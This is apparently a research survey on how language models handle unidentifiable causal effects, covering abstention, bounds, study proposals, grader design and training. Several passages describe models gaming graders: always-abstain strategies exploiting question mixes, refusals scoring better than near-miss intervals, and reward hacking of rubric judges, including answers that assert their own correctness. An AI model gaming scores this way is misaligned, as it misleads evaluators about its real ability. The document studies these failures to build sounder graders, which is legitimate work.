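One could argue that a model should always give its best guess, with caveats. The person asking often has to act anyway, and if the model abstains, they must guess themselves, perhaps with less information than the model has. Bounds don't show that some values in the range may be far more plausible than others. If a model has information from ten trials of similar drugs, all with small effects, reporting only "0 to 0.4" would omit useful evidence.

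The argument against giving a best guess is that people remember the number and forget the caveats. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. He blames incentives, since scientists are rewarded for strong findings and the public wants simple answers. With a language model, there is also the risk that thousands of people who ask similar questions may all get the same wrong guess, whereas thousands of human analysts would make different mistakes.

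The guess may also be little more than the raw association. For the two-worlds table, a model could easily output "about 0.4, though confounding is possible". But 0.4 is the largest possible effect under the two assumptions above, so it is a poor best guess.

A best guess is therefore reasonable when the model can name the outside evidence for it and keeps the guess separate from what the data show. Without such evidence, giving the range is more honest, and the person asking can still use the range to decide.

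### Combining the responses in one reply

A model can combine these responses. It should first check whether the effect is identifiable and, if it is, give an estimate with a margin of error. If it isn't, the model should explain why and ask for the fact that would help most, because the asker may already know it and asking takes far less effort than running a trial.

The model should next give the range that holds without assumptions and any narrower answers, each with the assumptions it needs. If the asker has a decision to make, the model should check whether every value in the range leads to the same choice. If so, it can recommend that choice without proposing a study. Otherwise it should propose a study that could finish in time to affect the decision. If the model offers a best guess, it should do so last and give the source.

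Here is such a reply to someone who supplies the two-worlds table and asks how well the treatment works:

> This table can't show whether the treatment helps or by how much. Of the people who took it, 80% recovered, compared with 40% of the others, but people who were likely to recover anyway may have been more likely to take it. Do you know how people came to take it? If they were chosen by lottery, the treatment raises the recovery rate by about 40 percentage points, give or take 6. If they chose for themselves, the average effect could be anything from a fall of 30 points to a rise of 70. It is between 0 and 40 if the treatment harms nobody and the people who took it would have recovered at least as often as the others had both groups taken it, or had neither. The table can't confirm either assumption. If you are deciding whether to give the treatment to everyone, how big a rise would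 make that worthwhile? If you accept both assumptions and need more than 40 points, you can already decide against it. If you need about 20, a trial would help most. Giving the treatment to a randomly chosen half of 400 people would measure the effect to within about 10 points.

The reply offers no best guess because the asker hasn't named the treatment, so the model has no outside evidence to use. If the asker named a drug, the model could add what earlier trials found.

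## How can a grader score abstention, bounds and study proposals?

The sample reply to the two-worlds table combined an abstention, several ranges and a proposed trial. Testing or training models on such replies requires scoring thousands of them, so a program or another model usually does the grading. On synthetic problems, this grader has access to far more information than the model it grades, including the structural causal model (SCM) that generated the data. It is still hard to decide what the grader should compare the reply with.

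Researchers have tried some of the possible schemes, while others are only proposals:

| Response | Scheme | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Compare the decision to abstain with the oracle label | Tested on language models |
| Abstention | Deduct points for wrong answers | Studied on factual questions |
| Abstention | Check a proof that the effect is unidentifiable | Proposal |
| Bounds | Compare the endpoints with computed bounds | Tested on statistical estimators, not on language models' answers |
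| Study proposal | Rerun the identification algorithm with the new data added | Proposal |
| Study proposal | Simulate the study | Proposal |
| Study proposal | Have a model mark it against a rubric | Tested on general research plans |
| Derivation | Search for a proof with the do-calculus | Tested on small graphs |
| All of these | Put the marks on one scale | Tested for numbers and abstentions; otherwise a proposal |

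### Why the true effect is a poor answer key

An SCM gives the exact true effect, so a grader can score a model's number by its distance from the truth when the effect is identifiable. When the effect is unidentifiable, this method rewards luck. In the two-worlds example, a model that answers 0.4 has no error in world A and an error of 0.4 in world B. If the problem generator produces world A nine times as often as world B, a model that always reports the raw difference will have an average error of only 0.04, which could be mistaken for skill. A model that abstains gets no credit because it gives no number to compare with the truth.

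In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that simulates a set of people once and gives an estimator different columns of the same data. One version includes the confounder, another a mediator, another an instrument, and another noisy proxies for the confounder. A stress-test version has none of these. The true effect is the same in every version, so a grader cannot use it to tell which versions justify an answer. The grader needs a separate label for that, which identification theory can supply.

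### Marking the decision to abstain

Leban and colleagues use such labels in CausalDS. If the effect is unidentifiable, or if the model abstains, their grader skips the numerical comparison and gives a right-or-wrong mark instead:

| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Effect identifiable | The usual score for the answer | 0 |
| Effect unidentifiable | 0 | 1 |

The hidden value of an unidentifiable effect never enters the score, so a lucky guess earns nothing.

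The scheme has two gaps. The grader counts an empty field as an abstention, so a model can get the mark without giving a reason. It also marks questions about the sign of the average treatment effect (ATE) according to whether the ATE itself is identifiable. The cholestyramine trial proved that the ATE was positive without identifying its value, so the grader would give a zero to the correct answer, "positive", on a question built from that trial. The label should instead record whether the data can determine the exact quantity in the question.

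### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined grade this way.

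Its remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-k$. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects $p - k(1-p)$ from answering. This is positive only if $p/(1-p) > k$, so to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the grader sets

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For $t = 0.75$, the paper's formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although its list of examples gives 2. With a penalty of 3, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points for a model that is 80% confident. At 70% confidence it is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. The paper recommends stating the threshold in the question. Otherwise, a model that abstains often and one that rarely does may each be best under some unstated threshold.

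Abstaining on a trivia question means that the model doesn't know the answer, but on a causal question "the data cannot show this" can be the correct answer, and CausalDS gives it a full point. This changes the penalty needed for a given confidence threshold. Let $p$ now be the model's probability that the effect is identifiable, and suppose that it would then get the number right. With a penalty of $m$ for a missed abstention, answering is worth $p - m(1-p)$ and abstaining is worth $1-p$. Answering is better when $p/(1-p) > 1 + m$, so a threshold of 75% needs a penalty of only 2. CausalDS has no penalty, so its threshold is 50%.

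A grader also has to avoid giving high scores to models that always do the same thing. In the next table, the model that never abstains gets every identifiable question right.

| Share of questions that are unidentifiable | CausalDS marks: always abstains | CausalDS marks: never abstains | Penalty of 3, abstention worth 0: always abstains | Penalty of 3, abstention worth 0: never abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
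| 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | −2.60 |

The mix of questions can make a useless strategy look good. On the hard CausalDS exam, 56 of the 97 right-or-wrong questions are unidentifiable, so a program that always abstained would pass 58% of the 97 in every run. Three of the twelve models scored below 58% when a question counted as passed only if the model passed it in all three runs. The published pass rate partly guards against this problem because it adds each false abstention on a numerical task to the total as a failure. The program that always abstained would then pass only 56 of 200, or 28%.

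A simpler safeguard is to average the success rates on identifiable and unidentifiable questions. A model that always abstains then scores at most 50%, and so does one that never abstains, whatever the mix of questions. Geng and colleagues go further and keep two separate scores, Utility for accepting valid claims and Safety for rejecting invalid ones.

A grader can ask for a probability instead of fixing a threshold. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model state a confidence $q$ with its answer, and combine the mark for correctness with a Brier score, the squared gap between $q$ and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The expected Brier penalty is lowest when $q$ equals the model's actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for stating 60%, and 0.4 for stating 100%.

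For causal questions, the model could state the probability that the effect is identifiable, and the grader could compare that probability with the oracle label. Users could then choose their own thresholds. Damani and colleagues tested the method on question answering, so applying it to identifiability is still a proposal.

### Checking the reason for an abstention

A right-or-wrong mark cannot distinguish a model that understood the problem from one that guessed "unidentifiable". Geng and colleagues want the model to name the threat and the missing information when it refuses to answer, so someone has to judge free text. On synthetic problems, a program could check the model's reason if the model had to give it as a proof in a fixed format.

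One possible proof is a hedge. The model lists the two groups of variables, and the program checks them against the graph. Another proof is a pair of SCMs. The program checks that both fit the assumptions, then computes the data distribution and the effect in each to confirm that the distributions match and the effects differ. Worlds A and B would pass. A pair of SCMs also works when the problem includes an assumption that a causal graph cannot express, such as a linear effect.

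The program can check the missing information named in an answer by adding it to the data and rerunning the ID algorithm. This would catch a needless request, such as the one for data on caution in the vaccine example.

A model may correctly classify an effect as unidentifiable but fail to prove it, so a proof should earn extra credit rather than be required for the basic mark.

### Why coverage and the interval score fail for bounds

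The simplest way to score a range is to check whether it contains the true effect, but the widest possible range always passes. For a yes-or-no outcome, the effect always lies between −1 and 1, so a model can pass by giving that range without looking at the data.

The usual correction is the interval score, which charges for width as well as for misses. CausalDS uses it for the confidence intervals of identifiable effects. For a range from $\ell$ to $u$, a true value $\tau$ and an error level $\alpha$, the score is

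$$(u - \ell) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(\ell - \tau,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(\tau - u,\,0),$$

and lower is better. At the 5% error level, each unit of distance between the range and the truth costs 40.

For the two-worlds table, the range that holds without further assumptions is −0.3 to 0.7. It scores 1.0 in both worlds because its width is 1 and it always contains the truth. A model that answers "0.35 to 0.45" scores 0.1 in world A and 0.1 + 40 × 0.35 = 14.1 in world B. If world B has probability $\pi$, the narrow range has an expected score of $0.1 + 14\pi$, which is lower, and therefore better, than 1.0 whenever $\pi$ is below about 6%.

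The honest range, 0 to 0.4, loses even when the two worlds are equally common. It then contains the truth every time and scores 0.4. If world B makes up less than 2.5% of the problems, the best possible answer is the single number 0.4.

The interval score works as intended here, but it evaluates a belief about one number rather than an identified set. Its expected value is lowest for the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that belief. Those percentiles mostly reflect sampling error when the effect is identifiable. When it isn't, they also depend on how common different worlds are in the simulations, as IV-ICL's bounds do. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* instead uses the full range of values to which its network gives any probability, because that range, unlike the percentiles, corresponds to the identified set.

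### Comparing endpoints with computed bounds

A better reference for a range is the identified set. The grader can compute the sharp bounds $L$ and $U$ for each problem and add up the errors in the answer's endpoints $\ell$ and $u$, giving $|\ell - L| + |u - U|$. Jung and colleagues measure endpoint errors this way for statistical estimators. The most accurate estimators paired TabPFN, a general-purpose predictor for tables, with explicit procedures for computing bounds. Applying this measure to language models' answers is a proposal.

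Sawarni and colleagues compare a model's confidence interval with a reference interval by dividing the length of their overlap by the length they cover together. This measure could also work. The next table applies both measures to the two-worlds example.

| Range given | Interval score in world A | Interval score in world B | Endpoint error | Overlap with −0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
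| −0.3 to 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.1 | 14.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Only the last two columns rank the honest range first. But the plain endpoint error ranks "0.35 to 0.45", which excludes most of the possible effects, ahead of "−1 to 1", which is true but useless. A grader can reverse this order by penalizing a range more for cutting off part of the identified set than for going beyond it. If the first kind of error gets three times the weight, the narrow range has an error of 2.7 and the widest one still has an error of 1.0.

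The reference answer has to rest on the same assumptions as the model's answer. If the treatment harms nobody, the correct range is 0 to 0.7, and a model that states this assumption should not lose marks for giving 0 as the lower bound. However, if the grader accepts any assumption, a model can assume that a lottery assigned the treatment and answer 0.4. The question should therefore either fix the assumptions or always require the range without any, with narrower ranges as extras.

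Linear programming can supply the reference bounds in many cases. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* also proves that its bounds are tight by constructing SCMs that reach them, and a grader could keep those SCMs to check the endpoints. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) says that linear programming gives sharp bounds for discrete variables, so tests that ask for bounds should start with discrete variables.

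Asking for numerical bounds is also easier than asking for formulas. *Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds* (2026) proves that, for instrumental variables, the number of linear expressions needed for sharp bounds can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

The model works from a sample, while the grader can compute the bounds from the exact distribution. A fair grader would therefore ignore errors within the sampling margin, which is about 0.03 for each bound in a sample of 1,000 people.

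Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2019), in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*, give a reason to decide in advance whether the model should name one compatible value or the whole set. They study rules that score forecasts against new observations. They prove that, under mild conditions, if some rule gives its best expected score only to the complete correct set, no rule can give its best expected score to every individual value in that set and to no other value.

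A grader can score a model's worst-case bounds on the average treatment effect (ATE) without knowing the true effect, so this method would work on real data too. The lower bound is minus the share of people whose treatment and outcome disagree (treated but still ill, or untreated but recovered). The upper bound is always 1 higher, so scoring the lower bound scores the whole range. The grader samples new people from the same population and records −1 for each person whose treatment and outcome disagree and 0 for everyone else. The score is the average squared distance between these values and the model's lower bound. If 30% of the population disagree in this way, that distance is smallest when the model answers −0.3, up to sampling error.

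By the theorem, no similar rule can give the same score to every number between −0.3 and 0.7 and a lower score to every number outside that range. To score answers this way, the grader has to work out the range first.

### Would the proposed study identify the effect?

A program can check a study proposal only if it has a definite form. Sawarni and colleagues show how this can work for analyses of existing data by having the model fill in fields for the type of design, treatment, outcome, control variables and details such as the instrument. Their grader accepts any list of controls that includes enough variables to remove the confounding and none that would introduce bias. The model they tested named the right type of design in 81% of cases but got every field right in only 38%, so a grader that checked only the type of design would have passed many flawed answers.

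For a new study, the fields could state which variables the researchers will randomise, which they will measure and whom they will sample. The program would then edit the graph, marking newly measured variables as observed and removing the arrows into randomised ones. It could then run the ID algorithm, or a version that accepts several experiments, to check whether the old and new data together identify the effect.

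In the earlier diet example, cholesterol affects heart disease, an unmeasured gene affects diet and cholesterol, and unmeasured stress affects diet and heart disease. Here is how the program would mark four proposals:

| Proposal | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise diet | Pass | Neither stress nor the gene can affect diet any longer |
| Measure stress | Pass | Adjusting for stress blocks both back-door paths |
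| Measure the gene | Pass | Adjusting for the gene and diet together blocks both |
| Recruit ten times as many people | Fail | The graph stays the same |

A grader that compared each proposal with the reference answer "randomise diet" would wrongly reject two good studies. The program also has to check overlap, which the graph does not show.

A study that narrows the range of possible effects without identifying the effect deserves partial credit. A grader could score it by the share of the original width that it removes. The cholestyramine trial left a range 0.388 wide, compared with 1 for a table of treatment and outcome alone, so a trial like this would score about 0.61.

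### Simulating the study

The ID algorithm assumes an unlimited sample, so a grader that relied on it alone would approve a trial with ten people in each group. In the two-worlds example, such a trial has a margin of error of about 40 percentage points, as large as the difference it is meant to detect. A grader can catch this by simulating the proposed study in the SCM many times, with the stated sample size and realistic dropout and non-compliance, and checking how often the result comes close to the true effect.

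Simulating a study in only one SCM would again reward lucky guesses. In world A, a proposal simply to collect more observational data would appear to work, because the estimate converges to the true effect. The grader should therefore simulate each study in at least two SCMs that fit the existing data but have different effects, and count the study as good only if it gives the right answer in all of them.

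### Marking cost and feasibility with a rubric

Some qualities of a study, such as whether it is ethical or feasible, do not appear in any graph. The usual way to grade them is with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) produced rubrics automatically in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. A language model read a published paper and wrote down the research goal and ten things that a good plan for it must include. Another model graded new plans against this list. For each item, it listed any violations of seven general guidelines, which cover matters such as overlooked flaws, cost and ethics. The score was the share of items with no violations.

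Machine learning experts rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. They also preferred the plans of a model trained on rubric scores to those of the original model in 70% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the rubrics measure real aspects of a plan's quality. But on feasibility, the experts preferred the trained model's plans only 36% of the time. During training, the grader's scores for cost and effort rose while a stronger model's scores fell. The rubric was therefore weakest on feasibility, cost and effort, which are the qualities a causal grader would most need it to assess.

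If the question includes a price list, a budget and a deadline, a program can add up a proposed study's costs and check the study against both limits, so the rubric only has to cover what a program can't compute. With a budget of $3 million, the $2 million diet trial from the earlier example passes and the $5 million cholesterol trial fails.

### How far to trust a model as judge

Experts disagree about research proposals, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts marked 50 proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The scores of the best three model judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. Goel and colleagues had a panel of three models compare plans and found weaker agreement with the experts' consensus, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

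*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) looked at whether a planned experiment would distinguish between rival hypotheses. Two experts' scores for individual answers correlated at 0.73 with each other but only at 0.41 and 0.54 with the model judges' scores, although the confidence intervals overlap. No answer in the sample got the lowest mark from both model judges, so it is unclear whether such judges can recognise a very bad design, which is what a grader most needs to do.

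Higher agreement figures can be misleading. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) reports substantial agreement between a model judge and a human expert, but only after its researchers had repeatedly revised the rubric to increase that agreement. A fair test would measure agreement on new plans with a new expert.

Judges also make systematic mistakes that models can exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared cheaper judges with a panel of three frontier models. On science answers, about 20% of GPT-4o-mini's judgments credited a criterion that the panel rejected, compared with 5.5% for the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. During training, both judges gave credit for half of a two-part criterion, for claims that the answer never made, and for ideas that were merely related to the right one.

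A criterion such as "names the hidden confounder and explains how the study removes its influence" makes the first error more likely, so splitting it in two is safer. But using a better judge cannot fix a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred a trained model's answers when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers without it.

Confident wording alone can raise a score. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that asserted their own correctness. When a judge rescored them with instructions not to reward such claims, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the noise but doesn't remove a bias they share, such as a preference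 for long answers.

### Checking a derivation symbolically

Where formal checks are possible, they avoid these problems. For example, a model may derive a correct formula for an identifiable effect that looks quite different from the reference formula. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoVerifier, a program that searches for a derivation linking the two. It applies every permitted rule of the do-calculus and of probability to the model's expression, then does the same to each result. If it reaches the reference expression, the two are equivalent under the causal graph.

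On more than 10,000 synthetic pairs of expressions, with graphs of up to ten variables, DoVerifier made no errors. He and colleagues also used it to mark four small language models on CLadder, an existing set of causal questions:

| Model | Marked correct by exact match | Marked correct by GPT-4o as judge | Marked correct by DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
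| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% |

For two of the models, the GPT-4o judge accepted fewer answers than exact matching did, so it must have rejected some answers that matched the reference exactly. The argument for DoVerifier is that it applies only valid rules. Its higher figures alone do not prove it is a better grader, because a lenient grader would also accept more answers.

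DoVerifier's verdict still depends on the graph. In these tests the language model supplied its own graph, and a wrong graph can make a wrong expression pass. A grader for synthetic problems should use the true graph. DoVerifier also handles only single probabilities such as $P(Y \mid do(X), Z)$, so it cannot check the front-door formula, which is a sum of products.

Another proposal is to check such formulas numerically. A grader could draw several random SCMs with the right graph, compute the formula from the data distribution of each, and compare the result with the true effect. A wrong formula might match the true effect in one SCM by coincidence but is very unlikely to match it in all of them.

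*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* tested a related verifier on questions with several correct answers. The verifier picked a valid answer from a language model's candidates 42% of the time, compared with about 30% for a majority vote, a model judge or a reward model. A larger judge still scored lower than the verifier.

### Putting the marks on one scale

Combining different marks into one score determines how much each counts relative to the others, sometimes by accident. The headline score in CausalDS, where lower is better, weights each type of task by the number of tasks. A false abstention adds 1 to the total before averaging, while a confidence interval adds its interval score divided by one plus the size of the true effect, up to a maximum of 10. Suppose the true effect is 0.4 and a model answers "0.45 to 0.55". The interval score is 0.1 for the width plus 40 × 0.05 for the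 miss, or 2.1, which becomes 1.5 after the division. A refusal would have added only 1. When a model's interval is likely to miss, even narrowly, refusing a question that it should answer can therefore improve its headline score.

A grader could instead score each reply by the decision it leads to, for example by the largest regret, in a natural unit such as recoveries per 1,000 people. But when the choice is between treating everyone and treating no one, the minimax-regret rule uses only the midpoint of the range. The unjustified range 0.1 to 0.3 would therefore get the same score as −0.3 to 0.7, which has the same midpoint.

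A workable compromise is to give most of the credit for recognising the problem and add smaller amounts for the rest. In this proposal, an unidentifiable question is worth up to 1 point:

- 0.5 for saying that the data cannot determine the effect
- up to 0.25 for the range, based on its overlap with the computed bounds and rescaled so that "−1 to 1" earns nothing
- up to 0.25 for a study that passes the identification check, works in simulation and fits the budget

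Presenting a single number as the effect costs 2 points. On identifiable questions, a correct estimate earns 1 and a false abstention 0.

| Reply to the two-worlds table | Score |
|---|---|
| "The effect is 0.4." | −2 |
| "The data cannot determine the effect." | 0.5 |
| Abstention, "between −1 and 1", and "more research is needed" | 0.5 |
| Abstention and the range −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Abstention, the range −0.3 to 0.7, and a randomised trial with 400 people | 1 |

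Under these marks, a model that can write the full reply should answer with a number only if it is more than 75% sure that the effect is identifiable. For a model that can only abstain, the threshold is about 71%. The weights depend on a judgment about what matters, and a funder of trials might reasonably give the study proposal more weight, so it is best to publish the separate marks as well as the total, as Leban and colleagues do.

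## How can a model be trained to respond this way?

Training a model to respond this way takes thousands of causal questions, each labelled with whether the data can answer it. A program can generate these, because the ID algorithm can determine whether an effect is identifiable in any given causal graph. Nobody appears to have used such labels to train a language model to abstain when a user asks for an effect that the data cannot identify. The nearest evidence comes from studies that trained models to do causal calculations, and from studies that trained models to respond well when a mathematics problem leaves out a fact it needs.

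### Generating the questions

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, describe a generator called UniCo that already carries out several of the necessary steps. A version for training abstention could work like this:

1. Sample a causal graph. UniCo starts with variables that have no causes and adds others one at a time, each with one or two causes among those already there. It rejects graphs with the same shape as earlier ones and shuffles the variable names, so that a name never reveals the direction of an arrow.
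2. Hide some variables, choose a treatment and an outcome, and run the ID algorithm. Store the formula if it succeeds and the hedge if it fails. For an unidentifiable effect, also compute the bounds and list some studies that would identify it.
3. Choose the equations, compute the true effect and generate a table of data. Check the treatment probabilities, since the algorithm's verdict assumes overlap.
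4. Write the story. In UniCo, one language model matches the variables to things in a news article or similar passage, and a second writes the question around them. Another model should then reconstruct the graph from the story, so that the program can discard stories that don't match.
5. Make a near-copy in which one arrow or one measured variable changes the verdict.
6. Train the model, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

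Random graphs produce too many easy questions. In UniCo, 58% of the questions about interventions and counterfactuals had a shortcut, such as an average treatment effect (ATE) that equals the raw difference between treated and untreated people. For interventions, Dai and colleagues find these cases with the swap rule of the do-calculus. Discarding many such questions cut their share to 38%. A model trained on the same number of unfiltered questions scored 1.7 points lower than one trained on the filtered set.

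### Ruling out shortcuts

A model could also learn shortcuts for deciding when to abstain. It might refuse to answer whenever a story mentions a hidden common cause, or answer whenever the data include another variable that looks useful, such as an instrument. The next table applies both rules to four kinds of problem.

| Problem | Correct response | Rule: refuse if there is a hidden common cause | Rule: refuse only if there is also no other variable to use |
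|---|---|---|---|
| Measured confounder | Answer | Right | Right |
| Hidden confounder, nothing else measured | Abstain | Right | Right |
| Hidden confounder, front-door variable measured | Answer | Wrong | Right |
| Hidden confounder, instrument measured | Abstain | Right | Wrong |

If the training set has no front-door problems, the first rule gets every question right, so training doesn't penalize the model for using it. The same is true of the second rule if the set has no instrument problems. With equal numbers of all four problem types, each rule scores 75%. Current models made both errors on the CausalDS exams.

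A model could still memorise "front door, so answer; instrument, so abstain". Near-copies make that rule fail as well:

| Original problem | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A vaccine works only through antibodies, and caution is hidden | The vaccine may also work through immune cells that nobody measured | Identifiable → unidentifiable |
| The same | Caution also affects antibodies | Identifiable → unidentifiable |
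| The same | The data include age, which affects only antibodies | Still identifiable |
| A lottery offers places on a course, and motivation is hidden | The data include motivation, the only confounder | Unidentifiable → identifiable |
| The same | The course changes everyone's earnings by the same amount | Unidentifiable → identifiable |
| The same | There is no lottery | Still unidentifiable |

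Two of these changes do not affect the verdict. Without such controls, a model could learn that any edit to a familiar story reverses the verdict. The ID algorithm cannot take the constant-effect change into account, so the generator needs a separate rule to label it.

The two problems in a pair can sometimes share a data file. For example, the earlier vaccine figures fit both the original vaccine problem and the version with immune cells. A model that looked only at the data would give the same answer to both problems and get one wrong.

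*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes similar pairs by deleting a single example from solvable language puzzles so that they become unsolvable. For causal questions, a grader could go further and give credit only when a model gets both members of a pair right. A model that always abstained or always answered would then get no credit on pairs in which only one question can be answered.

### What training on causal tasks has achieved

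Dai and colleagues generated 66,603 training questions of 18 types, ranging from simple probabilities to counterfactuals. One type gives a causal graph and asks whether an effect is identifiable, and another asks whether a variable satisfies the front-door criterion. These two types have 1,500 questions each. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers. They took the answers from three other open models and kept only the correct ones.

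| Model | Identifiability, before | Identifiability, after | Front door, before | Front door, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% | 83.7% | 44.9% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 79.8% | 44.2% | 78.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 52.2% | 73.7% | 37.8% | 73.5% |

These are yes-or-no questions, so before training the models did no better than chance. The training also helped on seven causal benchmarks from other researchers, where Qwen3-4B's average rose from 58.4% to 68.1%. Small models can evidently learn to judge identifiability when a question states the graph and asks for a yes-or-no answer.

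It is less clear whether the trained models would abstain when asked for a number. UniCo's numerical questions always have an answer, so the training might even strengthen the habit of giving one. On CausalDS, Gemini 3.1 Pro already showed a gap between judging whether a question can be answered and abstaining when it can't. UniCo also poses its identifiability questions only in symbols, not as stories. In a smaller experiment, Dai and colleagues trained a model on one form of question at a time (symbols, code or stories). Accuracy rose by 20.4 points on the form it was trained on, but by only 7.6 on the others.

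*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) compares five training methods on a 14-billion-parameter model. The training set, part of a collection called CauGym, has 3,500 questions on seven causal quantities, including the ATE and natural direct and indirect effects. Two of the methods, DPO and KTO, learn from a fixed collection of good and bad answers. Two others, PPO and GRPO, are forms of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

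| Training | Causal calculations (CaLM benchmark) | Questions with missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Brief initial fine-tuning only | 51.0% | 51.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.2% | 54.4% |
| DPO | 52.4% | 55.3% |
| KTO | 57.4% | 56.6% |
| PPO | 92.1% | 78.2% |
| GRPO | 93.5% | 86.5% |

For the last column, Chen and colleagues removed two necessary facts from each question and told the model to reply "LACK_CONDITION" if it could not solve the problem. The training questions all had numerical answers, so the model learned to spot missing facts without practising on questions that lacked them. This result is encouraging and favours reinforcement learning over imitation.

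But the test is easier than recognising an unidentifiable effect. The prompt invites the reply, and a model that always gave it would score 100%, since every question is missing something. Also, the missing facts are probabilities that the question should have stated and that a table of data would supply, whereas in world B the table is already complete.

CaLM's questions come from the same kind of generator as the training set, so the 93.5% score shows mastery of a familiar format. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the CauGym questions, its average on the seven outside benchmarks rose only from 58.4% to 60.2%. They used supervised fine-tuning for every dataset, though, and GRPO might have done better. An obvious next experiment would be to train a model on UniCo's broader questions with reinforcement learning.

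### Rewarding questions and conditional answers

Outside causal inference, researchers have already trained models to do more than refuse. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, call their method ACA-RL. A program takes a solvable problem, maps the steps to its solution and removes or blurs one fact that the solution needs. This produced 120,000 training problems. During training, a classifier sorts each reply into one of five kinds. Here are the rewards, with equivalent replies to the two-worlds table:

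| Kind of reply | Reward | Causal equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 | "How did people come to take the treatment?" |
| Gives a conditional answer | 0.6 | "The effect is 0.4 if a lottery decided who took it." |
| Abstains | 0.3 | "The table cannot show the effect." |
| States an assumption and gives a definite answer | −0.3 | "I assume there is no confounding. The effect is 0.4." |
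| Silently invents the missing fact | −1.0 | "The effect is 0.4." |

The second and fourth replies contain almost the same information, but their rewards differ by 0.9. Such replies are easier to tell apart in mathematics, where a conditional answer is a formula with an unknown left in it. A version of the reward for causal questions would have to define the difference carefully, perhaps by whether the reply makes clear that the condition may be false.

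Tong and colleagues compared ACA-RL with answer-only training on solvable problems and with refusal training, which rewards "I don't know" on unsolvable ones. In the results for Qwen3-8B below, the last three columns are ordinary mathematics tests.

| Training | Missing-premise score | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial fine-tuning only | 22.8 | 83.7 | 75.2 | 37.1 |
| Answer-only | 8.7 | 93.9 | 93.4 | 64.6 |
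| Refusal | 48.7 | 88.0 | 92.4 | 63.3 |
| ACA-RL | 51.7 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 64.2 |

Answer-only training made the model much better at mathematics but worse than before at handling missing facts. ACA-RL reversed that decline, but lowered scores by 2.4 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and by less than a point on the harder tests. Its lead over refusal training is small for this model but larger for Qwen3-14B (57.2 against 49.4). On an outside set of unsolvable problems, the refusal-trained model abstained more often (95% against 91%), so ACA-RL's advantage came from more informative replies.

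A judge model computed the missing-premise scores using the same five categories that the training rewarded. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning the rubric, and Tong and colleagues call for tests with independent scoring.

The mix of problems made a large difference. In shorter training runs, Tong and colleagues varied the share of problems with a missing fact:

| Share with a missing fact | Missing-premise score | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
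|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1 | 52.6 |

They chose to make 30% of the training questions unanswerable. If a causal training set consisted entirely of question pairs with opposite verdicts, half its questions would be unidentifiable, so it would probably need extra answerable questions to protect the model's other skills. It may also need long training, because the ACA-RL models learned early to abstain but took longer to learn to ask questions or give conditional answers.

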